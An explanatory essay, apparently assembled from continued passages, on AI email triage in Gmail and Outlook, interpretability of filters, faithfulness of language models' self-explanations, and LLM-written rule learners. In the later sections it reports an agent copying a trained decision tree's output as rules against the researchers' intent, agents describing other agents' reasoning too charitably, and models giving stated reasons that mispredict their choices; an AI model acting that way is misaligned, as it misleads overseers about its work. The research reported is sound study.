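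A language model can find information in the body of an email that the subject line doesn't mention. In Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026), a reviewer describes an email with the subject "A new post has been added to the wall". The reviewer's apartment complex sends dozens like it every month. AI Inbox found a warning about unauthorized parking in the body and added it to the list of topics. A keyword rule for the subject line would not have helped much, nor would a record of which of these emails the reviewer usually opened.

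The same reviewer found AI Inbox inconsistent. Some days the lists looked bare, and when the reviewer and a partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes showed it to only one of them. This could be intended personalization, since two people can have different histories with a sender, or it could be a mistake. The couple had no obvious way to tell which. The reviewer concluded that the feature was a useful safety net but that nobody should rely on it for important dates.

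According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, AI Inbox draws only on messages in Gmail's Primary tab, so mail that Gmail has sorted into another tab, such as Promotions or Social, can't appear. It also leaves out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and it doesn't support attachments or encrypted mail. If a school sends its news as a PDF with only "please see attached" in the body, AI Inbox has very little text to use.

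AI Inbox picks only from messages that Gmail has already sorted into the Primary tab, so an important message can be missed at either step. If Gmail put 18 of the parent's 20 important messages in Primary, and AI Inbox picked out 90% of those, she would see about 16. If the school switched to an outside mailing service and Gmail classified its messages as promotions, AI Inbox would miss them, just as her rule did.

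It is less clear what AI Inbox uses besides email. In May, Android Authority reported an earlier Google statement that the information came only from Gmail and from apps that share information with it by email. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) describes later updates that bring in information from other Google apps, such as Calendar.

AI Inbox has spread quickly, though only in the United States and in English. Google announced it on January 8, 2026, as a pilot for "trusted testers" (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle*). On May 19, Google extended it from subscribers to its most expensive AI plan to those on the two cheaper ones (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*). In October it began to reach paying business customers, and Google told their administrators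 that they would have no control over it (announcement reproduced in Releasebot, 2026, *Gmail Updates & Release Notes*). Mehta notes that people with personal accounts still need a paid AI subscription.

In *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Blake Barnes, who heads Gmail's product team, says Google relentlessly tests what its AI produces against a wide range of inputs. The interview includes no error rates to compare with those from 2010. Barnes also expects Gmail to move gradually from suggesting actions to carrying some out automatically for users who want this. An error in judging which mail matters could then cause Gmail to take the wrong action, as well as leave an item off a list.

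### Outlook's two filters

Focused Inbox, an older filter in Microsoft's Outlook that divides mail between a Focused tab and an Other tab, is almost certainly a learned filter. Microsoft's *Focused Inbox for Outlook* says that it runs on the same algorithm as its predecessor, Clutter, and Practical 365's *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* (2025) says that both use learning models to understand how the owner deals with email. Cedar Crest College's *Turn On/Off Focused Inbox in Outlook Client and Mobile Devices* adds that Focused Inbox takes account of the people a user interacts with and improves with use. However, a Microsoft article promoting a newer feature makes Focused Inbox sound cruder than it is, calling it a rules-based approach and contrasting it with software that learns from behaviour.

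The newer feature, Prioritize my inbox, uses Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot to give each new message a high, normal or low priority. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, the factors include the people on the thread, their job titles and the content, and Copilot favours mail that requires action. A company's mail system can supply job titles, which a private account usually lacks. Users must also type at least one criterion of their own, such as "It's from my manager", so the feature is partly a filter that follows instructions.

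Like AI Inbox, Copilot skips some mail. It doesn't evaluate messages that a rule has moved out of the inbox, meeting invitations, encrypted messages it can't read, mail that the sender marked as low importance, or mail with very little content. If the parent's landlord writes only "Can you call me?", the message would stay in her inbox without a priority, and she would miss it if she had set Outlook to show only high-priority mail. Otherwise she would see it in its usual place, because Copilot adds its marks to the ordinary message list, whereas AI Inbox has a separate page.

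Microsoft reported that more than 2,000 organizations, with a combined 3.7 million email accounts, had access to Prioritize my inbox. It has since removed one part of the feature, a separate priority view in the mobile apps. Microsoft announced the removal in February 2026 "in response to user feedback and costs", according to a notice copied in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Outlook for iOS/Android*. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* still lists the prioritizing itself.

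### What the owner can change

All of these products give users some control, but the controls differ in how much they reveal about what will happen to later mail.

| Filter | What the owner can do | Stated effect on later mail |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail importance markers | Correct a marker | Helps Gmail learn what the owner finds important |
| Gmail importance markers | Stop the use of past actions | Gmail no longer predicts importance from them |
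| Gmail AI Inbox | Remove a to-do, or rate an item good or bad | None stated |
| Outlook Focused Inbox | Choose "Always move" for a sender | All future mail from that sender goes to the chosen tab |
| Outlook Prioritize my inbox | Add or change typed criteria | Copilot applies them to new mail only |

"Always move" is the only option whose effect the owner can predict exactly, because it is a filter rule attached to a learned filter. The reviewer of AI Inbox wanted a similar way to specify which emails it should always or never show. Google's help page for the feature lists no such setting. It does describe a button that marks all the emails in a topic as read, including in the ordinary inbox.

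Correcting a learned filter is less precise than it looks. Suppose the parent marks a lunch menu as unimportant, and Gmail still learns by its 2010 formula. The menu has a score of 0.7 and ten features, eight of which, including the sender, it shares with the pick-up notices. The correction lowers the weights of all ten features equally. With the earlier values for a manual correction, the next pick-up notice would fall from 0.7 to about 0.29, although she had no complaint about those notices. If she keeps acting on the notices and ignoring the menus, the weights for "menu" and "pick-up" will gradually diverge, but she can't see which weights her click has changed.

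She could instead tell Gmail to stop using her past actions. Google offers this setting only in a browser, but it also applies to the phone app. She would then presumably get something closer to the global model, which had an error of 45% on the marked messages in 2010, compared with 31% for the full system. AI Inbox has its own checkbox to show or hide it. It also depends on Gmail's smart features, which she could switch off in the general settings. However, she would also lose writing and search suggestions, which Kyoto University's *What are smart features in Gmail?* lists among those features.

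Users cannot see their personal weights, the threshold, or the instructions that a company gives its language model. Practical 365 calls Microsoft's feature a "black box" whose only control is the criteria that users type. It offers sensible guesses about the built-in instructions that Copilot also follows, such as giving priority to mail from the user's manager or regular correspondents. If a typed criterion conflicts with a built-in instruction, the user cannot look up which takes precedence.

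## What makes a filter inspectable

A filter can be transparent in at least four ways, and it may have some of these properties without the others. It is readable if a person can understand its text. It is executable if the text alone determines the decision, so that anyone who applies it to the same message gets the same result. It is faithful if the text describes what the system does, and predictable if a person can work out what will happen to a new message.

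Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced after a decision. The strictest kind of transparency requires that a person can work through every step from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. A weaker kind requires only that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. A third kind, which is of little use to somebody looking for a lost email, concerns the training method, for example whether it always arrives at the same solution.

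### Five filters compared

The table applies the four properties to filters that the parent with 200 messages a week might use.

| Filter | Readable | Executable | Faithful | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five short rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the message in hand |
| 5,000 accumulated rules | One at a time | Yes | Yes | Rarely without software |
| Score with hundreds of weights | Barely | Yes, with the threshold | Yes | Not without software |
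| One-sentence instruction | Yes | No | Not guaranteed | Roughly |
| Reason given afterwards | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A set of five short rules does well on every criterion for inspectability, but the rules accurately describe only their own part of the filtering, because the spam check runs before them.

A long list of rules is harder to inspect. Lipton argued that rules are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that a person can't work through a very large number of simple rules in their head. At three seconds per rule, the parent would need more than four hours to check a message that matched none of the 5,000 rules.

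How easily a user can inspect a filter may depend less on the number of rules than on how they interact. Suppose she has 5,000 rules. If 4,990 of them each block one address, she can search the list for the sender and read the other ten. If any rule can override any other, about 12.5 million pairs might conflict.

Rules can also hide a simple idea. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree, a set of branching if-then tests, that has to learn the boundary y = x. The tree "shatters" this line into so many rules that they are no more informative to a person than a neural network's weights. Something similar would happen if the parent wanted mail from anyone she answers more often than she ignores. A program that can test only one count at a time would need a rule for one answer and no ignored messages, another for two answers and at most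 one ignored message, and so on. She could understand each rule without seeing that together they select the people she usually answers.

Priority Inbox calculates this kind of score. If Google gave the parent her weights, the threshold and the definition of every feature, she could reproduce the filter's decisions in a spreadsheet. The weights would still be hard to interpret, because the meaning of each one depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also accounts for old age and weak immunity. Similarly, "from the school" could have a negative weight if another feature already raised the score based on how often she reads the school's mail. The weights also change as she uses her inbox, so her spreadsheet would soon be out of date.

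The one-sentence instruction is the easiest of the five to read. But "anything about the school that matters" doesn't determine whether the agent shows the lunch menu. That depends on the language model and the rest of its prompt. The sentence describes what the parent wants, and the agent may do something else. She can still predict much of what it will do, such as hiding most advertisements, because she and the model probably understand the sentence in similar ways. People predict what their colleagues will do in much the same way, without knowing how their brains work.

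### Reasons given after the decision

In December 2010, Gmail began to show a short reason when a user hovered over the marker on an important message. Takacsi-Nagy (2010) wrote in *A Priority Inbox update* that users had asked why Gmail classified certain messages as important. The two examples of these reasons were "Important because you marked it as important" and "Important mainly because of the people in the conversation."

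The second reason can be true and still mislead. Suppose the threshold is 1.0, and the people in the conversation add 1.2 to the score of every email from the school office. The words in a pick-up notice add another 0.2, so it scores 1.4 and Gmail marks it important, mainly because of the people. The parent might then expect Gmail to mark the lunch menu from the same office too. But the words in the menu subtract 0.6, so it scores only 0.6 and isn't marked. The reason leaves out the words and the threshold, and she needs both to predict the next decision.

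*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that this is a general problem. Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates most of a black box's behaviour. It can't match the black box everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. For the parent, the explanation would be wrong for 20 messages a week, and she wouldn't know which ones.

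An explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still be unfaithful, because it may rely on different features than the model does. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

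An explanation of a learned filter could fit most mail and still be wrong. Suppose the filter hides mail from senders who write to thousands of people, and somebody explains it as "hides anything with an unsubscribe link". Bulk mail would rarely expose the mistake, because nearly all of it has such a link. But if a school with a small mailing list added an unsubscribe link to its notices, the filter would still show them, although the explanation predicts that it would hide them.

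Rudin prefers using models that people can understand from the start. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. However, Rudin makes this case most strongly for structured data with meaningful features. An email's sender and date are already such features, but somebody would have to create one for whether a neighbour is waiting for an answer.

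### From reading rules to controlling a filter

The argument that rules give users control has three premises, each partly true: users can read the rules, reading them lets users predict what the filter will do, and predicting this lets users correct the filter.

The Information Lens study supports the first premise, since none of the office workers in it reported difficulty writing rules. But the longest list had 35 rules. Software can also make lists harder to read, as on the social media platforms where users can't search their own muted words.

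The second premise holds for a message that has already arrived. It is weaker for future mail, which is what people worry about when they set up a filter. The parent could read her "lease" rule many times without realizing that it also matches "please", and Reddit's moderators had similar trouble foreseeing what their rules would match.

The text also has to be accurate. In an experiment described in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people saw an AI's decisions with explanations of varying correctness, then tried to name the feature behind the decisions. Fourteen people succeeded when the explanations were fully correct and 17 when they were 85% correct, but only four did at 70% and two at 55%. A few errors evidently did little harm, but an explanation that is wrong a third of the time may be nearly useless for learning the rule. The paper also notes that people can learn to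 predict an AI's decisions without being able to put the pattern into words. Some of what users know about a filter therefore comes from watching it work, and they could learn about an agent in the same way.

Researchers have tested the third premise more directly than the others. From 2010 to 2015, Todd Kulesza and colleagues ran experiments on "explanatory debugging", in which a learned classifier shows people the reasons for its decisions and they correct it by editing those reasons.

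### Correcting a classifier by editing its reasons

*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) is the study closest to a real inbox. In it, 22 students without a computer science background worked in pairs to file 50 emails from the energy company Enron into five folders. A classifier had learned from 20 messages in each folder how likely each word was to appear there. The students could ask why a message was going to a certain folder and see a bar for each word. Dragging a bar up or down immediately changed the predictions for the whole inbox.

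The pairs ran into an average of 29 obstacles in 40 minutes, while filing about 16 messages. The most common obstacle, at 40%, was choosing which of about 6,000 words to change. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" and rejected each because it could just as well belong in another folder. Another 28% of the obstacles concerned how a change would affect other messages. Only 12% concerned how to use the bars, such as which way to drag one. The students could read the classifier's reasons but couldn't tell from them how to fix it. They asked most for concrete advice about which word to change and by how much, and for a preview of the result.

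*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) reports an earlier experiment that compared different kinds of information about a program's predictions. In it, 74 people corrected a program that sorted passages of interview-style transcripts into four categories. Every version of the program displayed its main reasons, let people add their own and marked the predictions that had just changed. One version gave more detail about the logic, including words whose absence had affected a decision. Another showed its confidence in each prediction and how its predictions were spread across the categories. A third had all of these features.

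The researchers measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Kulesza and colleagues compared each program with one that had learned only from people's changes to the categories, not from the reasons they gave. Only the version with extra information about its predictions did significantly better, by 18% on average. Individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. With the other versions, including the one with all the features, many corrections did more harm than good. The researchers caution that display design may explain some of the difference. Still, the result fits what happened with handwritten rules on social media, where seeing which old comments a rule would catch helped people more than rereading the rule.

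The most successful version of explanatory debugging gave people far fewer words to manage. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested EluciDebug, a program that looked like an email client and sorted messages about hockey and baseball. It started with ten words and ten labelled messages. Of 77 people with little or no programming experience, 40 could see the reasons for each prediction and add, remove or adjust words. The other 37 could only move messages to the right folder. Each person had 30 minutes.

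| | Could edit reasons | Could only label messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a small set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the program works | 15.8 of 24 | 10.4 of 24 |

People who could edit the reasons understood the program better, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much. But they scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about how the program used the number of messages already in each folder, even though the explanation covered this. Across all participants, those who understood the program better tended to have more accurate classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

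The third row of the table counts against the argument that people need readable rules to control a filter. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the people who had never seen the reasons for a classifier's decisions had the better filter. They had corrected it by labelling almost four times as many messages. Labelling is therefore another way to control a filter, and an owner with plenty of examples may not need to read the filter at all.

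The parent doesn't have many examples. At twelve school messages a week, she would need 15 weeks to label 182 of them, and the school might change its newsletter by then. Editing the filter's reasons suits her better, as long as there are few of them and she can see at once what each change does. But a list of ten words is unlikely to identify the messages she needs to answer, since they may not share distinctive words the way messages about hockey ("goalie") or baseball ("pitcher") do.

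### Whether a language model can state its own rule

A language model can produce an explanation in ordinary language whenever asked. If that explanation accurately described the rule an agent was applying, the agent's owner could read it instead of examining the model's weights.

Early evidence on whether language models can state the rules they apply was discouraging. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models five-word strings labelled true or false by a simple rule, such as whether the string contained "lizard". The models had to label new strings and then state the rule. The researchers tested each model on the three rules it applied best. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, stated the rule correctly 7% of the time, and its successor GPT-4 did so 72% of the time.

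The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on ten rules until it labelled more than 90% of strings correctly, including strings designed to trick it. In 200 attempts, it never stated the right rule. After more training, this time on correct statements of rules, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly. These rules were about as simple as the parent's test for "lease".

GPT-4's better result doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge. The labelled examples were in the prompt, so the model could have found the rule by studying them, as a person would. Correct labels also can't prove which rule a model uses. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model might follow the rule "contains 'lizard' or the made-up word 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would notice until the made-up word appeared in an input.

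Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed an experiment that removes the first of these problems. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options of one kind, such as two condos or two refrigerators. They gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of the options' five attributes, so one character might strongly prefer low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, without showing the models the weights.

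The researchers had the models make new choices and estimated from these which weights they were using. In separate sessions, they asked the models to report their weights. This meant a model couldn't work out its weights by looking back at its choices, and it couldn't guess them from common sense because they were random. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models used, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

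| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the characters' preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The practice also helped with choices the researchers had not trained the models to make. For those choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

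The reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the real weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74. An agent whose reports were this accurate could probably tell the parent that the sender matters a great deal and the length of the message very little, but she couldn't rely on it to rank two features of similar importance.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models examine themselves. Learning a preference may also teach a model to describe it. The difference matters little to the owner of an inbox as long as the reports stay accurate on new kinds of mail. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the experiment concerns stable tendencies rather than the computation behind a single answer. This limitation matters more in practice, because the parent will more often want to know why the agent hid a particular message.

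*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results on whether models have special access to their own workings. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) builds on the design with random preferences. It separately measures whether a model's choices follow the preferences it was meant to learn and whether its report matches its actual choices. An agent could fail at either one alone. It might ignore the parent's instruction and accurately describe what it did instead, or sort her mail as she asked and give a false reason.

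In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had small models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between two drugs, policies or software products that differed on four attributes. The models also named the attribute that mattered most for each choice. The researchers fitted a simple weighted score to each model's earlier choices. This score predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute that most influenced the score matched the one the model named only 61% of the time.

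The gap overstates the problem, because when the score predicted the wrong option, its top attribute favoured that option and could hardly match a reason for the one the model had chosen. Among the correct predictions, the match was probably closer to 76% (61 ÷ 80). But often only one or two of the four attributes favoured the chosen option, so even a guess would have matched fairly often. The score is also only the researchers' reconstruction, and it may sometimes have been wrong when the model was right. In three of the four model families, the reasons matched better when the models reasoned more before answering.

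What the parent most needs from a reason is help in predicting the next decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, both with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

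gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 85%, they would eliminate a quarter of the errors, a gain of 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This is some of the best evidence that a model's stated reasons contain information about how it decides. However, the predictors were language models, and a busy parent may learn less from an explanation than they did.

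Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong. For the leading models, about 7% were. At that rate, if the parent used one explanation a day to guess how her agent would treat a similar message, she would get a highly misleading one about twice a month.

One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a car should swerve. Going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, on the stated principle that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle was clear and easy to apply, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the wrong answer.

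## How much of an agent's triage can be written as rules

A model's stated principle, like GPT-5.2's about the swerving car, only describes how the model decides. Filter rules are easier to test because the owner can run both the rules and the agent on the same mail and count how often their decisions match.

Writing an agent's triage down as rules can mean two things. The rules might show the messages the user wants to see, or they might show the messages the agent would have shown. Precision and recall measure how well rules match the user's wishes. Fidelity measures how well they match the agent:

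fidelity = messages on which the rules and the agent make the same decision ÷ all messages

Rules meant to replace the agent should match the parent's wishes, while rules meant to explain it should match its decisions, including its mistakes. These aims can conflict. If the agent wrongly hides a message headed "Your tenancy", a rule that showed it would serve the parent better but lower the rules' fidelity to the agent.

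Like accuracy, fidelity can be high for a useless filter. If the agent shows the parent 25 of her 200 messages, a rule that hides every message has a fidelity of 87.5%.

### Rules learned from filed mail

A program can learn a user's preferences from mail the user has already sorted. In 1996 Cohen compared two programs that do this. One, RIPPER, writes keyword rules to identify mail in a category. It builds each rule by adding tests, such as "the subject contains 'talk'", one at a time until the rule matches no message from outside the category. It writes more rules for the messages it has missed, then trims the whole set of rules.

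The other program used TF-IDF, a method that gives a word in a message more weight if it is frequent in that message and rare in other mail. The program added up the weights from a category's messages and subtracted those from other messages to get a profile of the category. New mail went into the category if it was close enough to the profile. The profile depends on every word, so it is harder for a person to read than RIPPER's few keywords.

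Cohen wanted to know how much accuracy the readable rules would cost. On Cohen's own mail folders, they cost very little:

- On 269 messages from a visit to Sydney, filed largely by sender, RIPPER was significantly better in 68 comparisons and significantly worse in 52, out of about 3,000.
- On 397 messages about editing a journal, filed by subject matter, it was better in 161 comparisons and worse in 184, out of 892.
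- On 2,162 messages about organizing a conference, it was better in 146 and worse in 355, out of 1,494. Even here, the programs agreed on nearly 98% of test cases.

Most of the journal folders each held the correspondence about one submitted paper, and those messages probably shared an author's name or some words from a title. The folders are therefore weak evidence that keyword rules can sort mail by meaning.

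The eleven categories into which the Ishmail users had sorted this mail by hand were a harder test. RIPPER did better overall, and on six of the eleven its error rate was less than half that of the word weights. The table shows four of the categories. A program that never put anything in a category would have an error rate equal to that category's share of the mail.

| Category | Share of the mail | Error of learned rules | Error of word weights |
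|---|---|---|---|
| An association | 5.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Talks | 25.4% | 8.2% | 20.1% |
| Personal | 24.6% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| To do | 0.68% | 0.73% | 0.67% |

The rules worked well for talks, whose announcements usually contain words such as "abstract" and "speaker". They barely helped with personal mail. For "to do", their error rate was 0.73%, slightly worse than that of a program that ignored the category completely. Only 12 messages belonged to the category, so either the lack of examples or the difficulty of the category may explain the failure.

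### A language model that writes the rules

Thirty years later, Cohen returned to the problem with two colleagues and had a language model write the rules. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) describe CLIPPER in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*. The program prompts the model for one rule at a time and tests each rule on labelled examples. They mainly used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, which writes each rule as a short piece of Python code. The code can include patterns that match "lease" but not "please".

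Suppose the parent labels her 200 messages as wanted or unwanted. CLIPPER first gives every message the same weight and hides them all by default. That default is wrong for the 20 wanted messages, so CLIPPER raises their weights until they make up about half of the total. It then samples up to 100 messages, favoring those with higher weights, and prompts the language model for one rule that picks out a group of wanted messages.

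The model might propose showing everything from the school. The surrounding program, known as the harness, runs this rule on all 200 messages and calculates a weight for it:

α = ½ × ln((p + ε) ÷ (q + ε))

Here p is the total weight of the wanted messages the rule matches, and q is the total weight of the unwanted ones. The small number ε, which is 1 divided by twice the number of messages, prevents division by zero. The school rule matches eight wanted messages and four unwanted ones, which gives p = 0.198, q = 0.011 and a rule weight of 1.34. The default score is −1.09, so a school message scores −1.09 + 1.34 = 0.25. CLIPPER shows messages that score above zero, so it would show all twelve from the school.

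The harness keeps a rule only if √p − √q is large enough. Otherwise it drops the rule and adjusts the default. After keeping the school rule, it divides the weights of the eight wanted school messages by 3.8, because the rule matched them correctly, and multiplies the weights of the four unwanted ones by 3.8, because the rule got them wrong. This makes the next sample more likely to include the lunch menus that the rule let through and the 12 wanted messages that it missed. If the model proposes a rule that matches all six lease messages and nothing else, that rule gets a weight of 2.11, higher than the school rule's because it makes no mistakes.

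The process repeats for a set number of rounds. The finished filter is ordinary code, so no language model runs when new mail arrives. The same message always gets the same score, and the parent can check that score by adding the weights of the matching rules to the default.

Fixed code can also avoid a model's biases. Kumar and colleagues mention that investigators at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages from a hacking incident. In the same investigation, AI agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning too charitably, which would have been a problem if they had classified the messages directly.

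### How well CLIPPER's rules work on text

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on two collections of spam and three collections of reviews, which it had to classify as positive or negative. They compared it with a learned decision tree and with SLIPPER, an older program that weights rules in the same way but finds them by statistical search.

| Error rate | CLIPPER, 50 examples | CLIPPER, 750 examples | SLIPPER, 750 examples | Decision tree, 750 examples |
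|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 8.4% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| YouTube comment spam | 18.1% | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 36.7% | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 37.3% | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| IMDb film reviews | 40.7% | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |

CLIPPER beat SLIPPER on all five collections, but its rules still misjudged a fifth to a quarter of the film reviews. Spam tends to repeat certain words, while reviewers can complain in many ways with no words in common. The parent's mail from other people is more like the reviews in this respect.

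The language model may have seen these well-known collections in its training, which could make CLIPPER look better than it is. The researchers therefore also used a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training data ended. CLIPPER got 6.9% of them wrong, against 8.4% for SLIPPER, a smaller lead than on most of the older collections.

CLIPPER's filters were usually short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version and training size, although one version's filters ranged from 1 to 74. These counts come from tables of data, such as census and customer records, and text may need more rules. A filter with few rules can still be long to read. The median filter for extracting a single kind of value from medical notes, such as a patient's weight, had six rules but about 80 lines of code.

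With 1,200 examples from the data tables, filters requested all at once were wrong 24.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for filters built rule by rule. A parent who asks a chatbot to write all her mail rules at once may likewise do worse than one who tests each rule on old mail before asking for the next.

Rules that are easy to read can come from a trained model. When Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, an agent running OpenAI's model Sol installed existing learning software in 10 of its 24 runs. In one case it trained a decision tree and copied the result as if-then rules, although the researchers had meant the agent to work out the rules from the examples itself. An inbox owner may not care where a rule came from if it works on new mail, but she can't tell from the text whether anyone thought about why it should work.

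### Format and meaning

Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, found a similar gap between words and meaning. In their program, a language model writes a set of rules, then repairs them after seeing groups of the mistakes those rules make. The program accepts a repair only if it works on examples set aside for testing. They used it to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

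For information with a recognizable format, such as dates and case numbers, the model's first rules scored 0.74 on F1, which combines precision and recall. For names, places, organizations and other items that depend on meaning, they scored only 0.07. Tested repairs raised the first score to about 0.84 and the second to about 0.44, so the rules for items that depend on meaning improved more but still performed much worse.

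A person can also correct a readable rule in one sentence. One of RuleChef's rules wrongly labeled case numbers such as 1432/03 as quantities. Kovács and colleagues pointed this out in one sentence and gave similar feedback on two other rules. A single 92-second round of repairs raised F1 for quantities from 0.06 to 0.36. The score for another category, which they had not mentioned, fell from 0.40 to 0.38. That drop is within the program's normal variation between runs, but it is a reason to retest the whole set after changing any rule.

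Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER and RuleChef on sorting bank customers' questions into five topics, such as exchange rates and card arrival. With 200 training examples, CLIPPER got 8.0% wrong and RuleChef 39.7%. The comparison disadvantages RuleChef because its rules covered only about half of the questions, and the researchers assigned the rest to the most common topic. RuleChef can instead pass a question to a language model when no rule matches.

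### What decides each of the 200 messages

The parent's messages differ in what information a filter needs to sort them correctly. For some, the sender or a few words are enough. Others require understanding the text, and some depend on what is going on in her life that week. The split in the table is invented but fits the totals used so far.

| What decides | Messages | Number per week | Number that matter |
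|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Bulk mail from regular senders | 120 | 0 |
| Words | Other bulk mail (30), lease (6), lunch menus (2) | 38 | 6 |
| Meaning | School notices (7), other people (25) | 32 | 10 |
| Her current situation | School reminders (3), other people (7) | 10 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **20** |

Rules about senders and words can settle 158 of the 200 messages (79%), but only six of the 20 that matter. The share of mail that rules handle therefore overstates how much of an agent's work they can do, because they don't settle most of the difficult decisions.

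The 32 messages that depend on meaning include a neighbour's "Let me know about Friday" and another neighbour's "Let me know if you get tired of these jokes". Only the first needs an answer, but a rule for "let me know" would match both. A longer rule could separate these two but would probably fail on the next similar pair.

The last ten messages can't be sorted from their text. A reminder to return a permission form matters only if she still has the form, and the wording is the same either way. Rules can use a few facts about her situation, such as whether she has already replied in a conversation, if the mail program records them. An agent with access to her calendar might have more of these facts. But if she has already answered her neighbour in person, neither rules nor an agent can take that into account unless she provides that fact. On these messages, an agent's advantage depends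 more on what information it has than on how well it reads.

Rules can still avoid losing any of this mail by showing all 42 messages they can't classify, much as the parent's widest rule let in everyone under "other people". An agent would be useful to her mainly if it could shorten that list without hiding any of the 14 messages that matter.

### Learning rules from a model's decisions

Rules that explain an agent need to match its decisions, so a program has to learn the rules from those decisions instead of the user's labels. RuleChef can do this in what Kovács and colleagues call observation mode. It records a language model's inputs and answers, then learns rules from these pairs.

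They tried it on the bank questions, using a language model that sorted 98% of them correctly.

| Answers observed | Rules learned | Questions covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 20.5% | 92.7% |
| 25 | 24 | 42.5% | 95.3% |
| 50 | 40 | 49.5% | 96.0% |

The precision figures compare the rules with the correct topics, not with the model's answers. Because the model was nearly always right, the rules probably matched its answers about as often on the questions they covered. Coverage was weaker. Going from 25 to 50 observed answers added 16 rules but only seven percentage points of coverage. Forty rules are already a lot to read, and they covered only half of the questions on five topics, some of which, such as exchange rates, have obvious keywords.

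This approach needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so an owner could in principle use it on a commercial agent whose workings are secret. The parent could save the agent's decisions for four weeks, have a program learn rules from the first three, and measure fidelity on the fourth. Testing on later mail matters because senders and wording change. If the agent treats the same message differently on different occasions, no fixed set of rules could match it every time.

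### Reading variables inside a classifier

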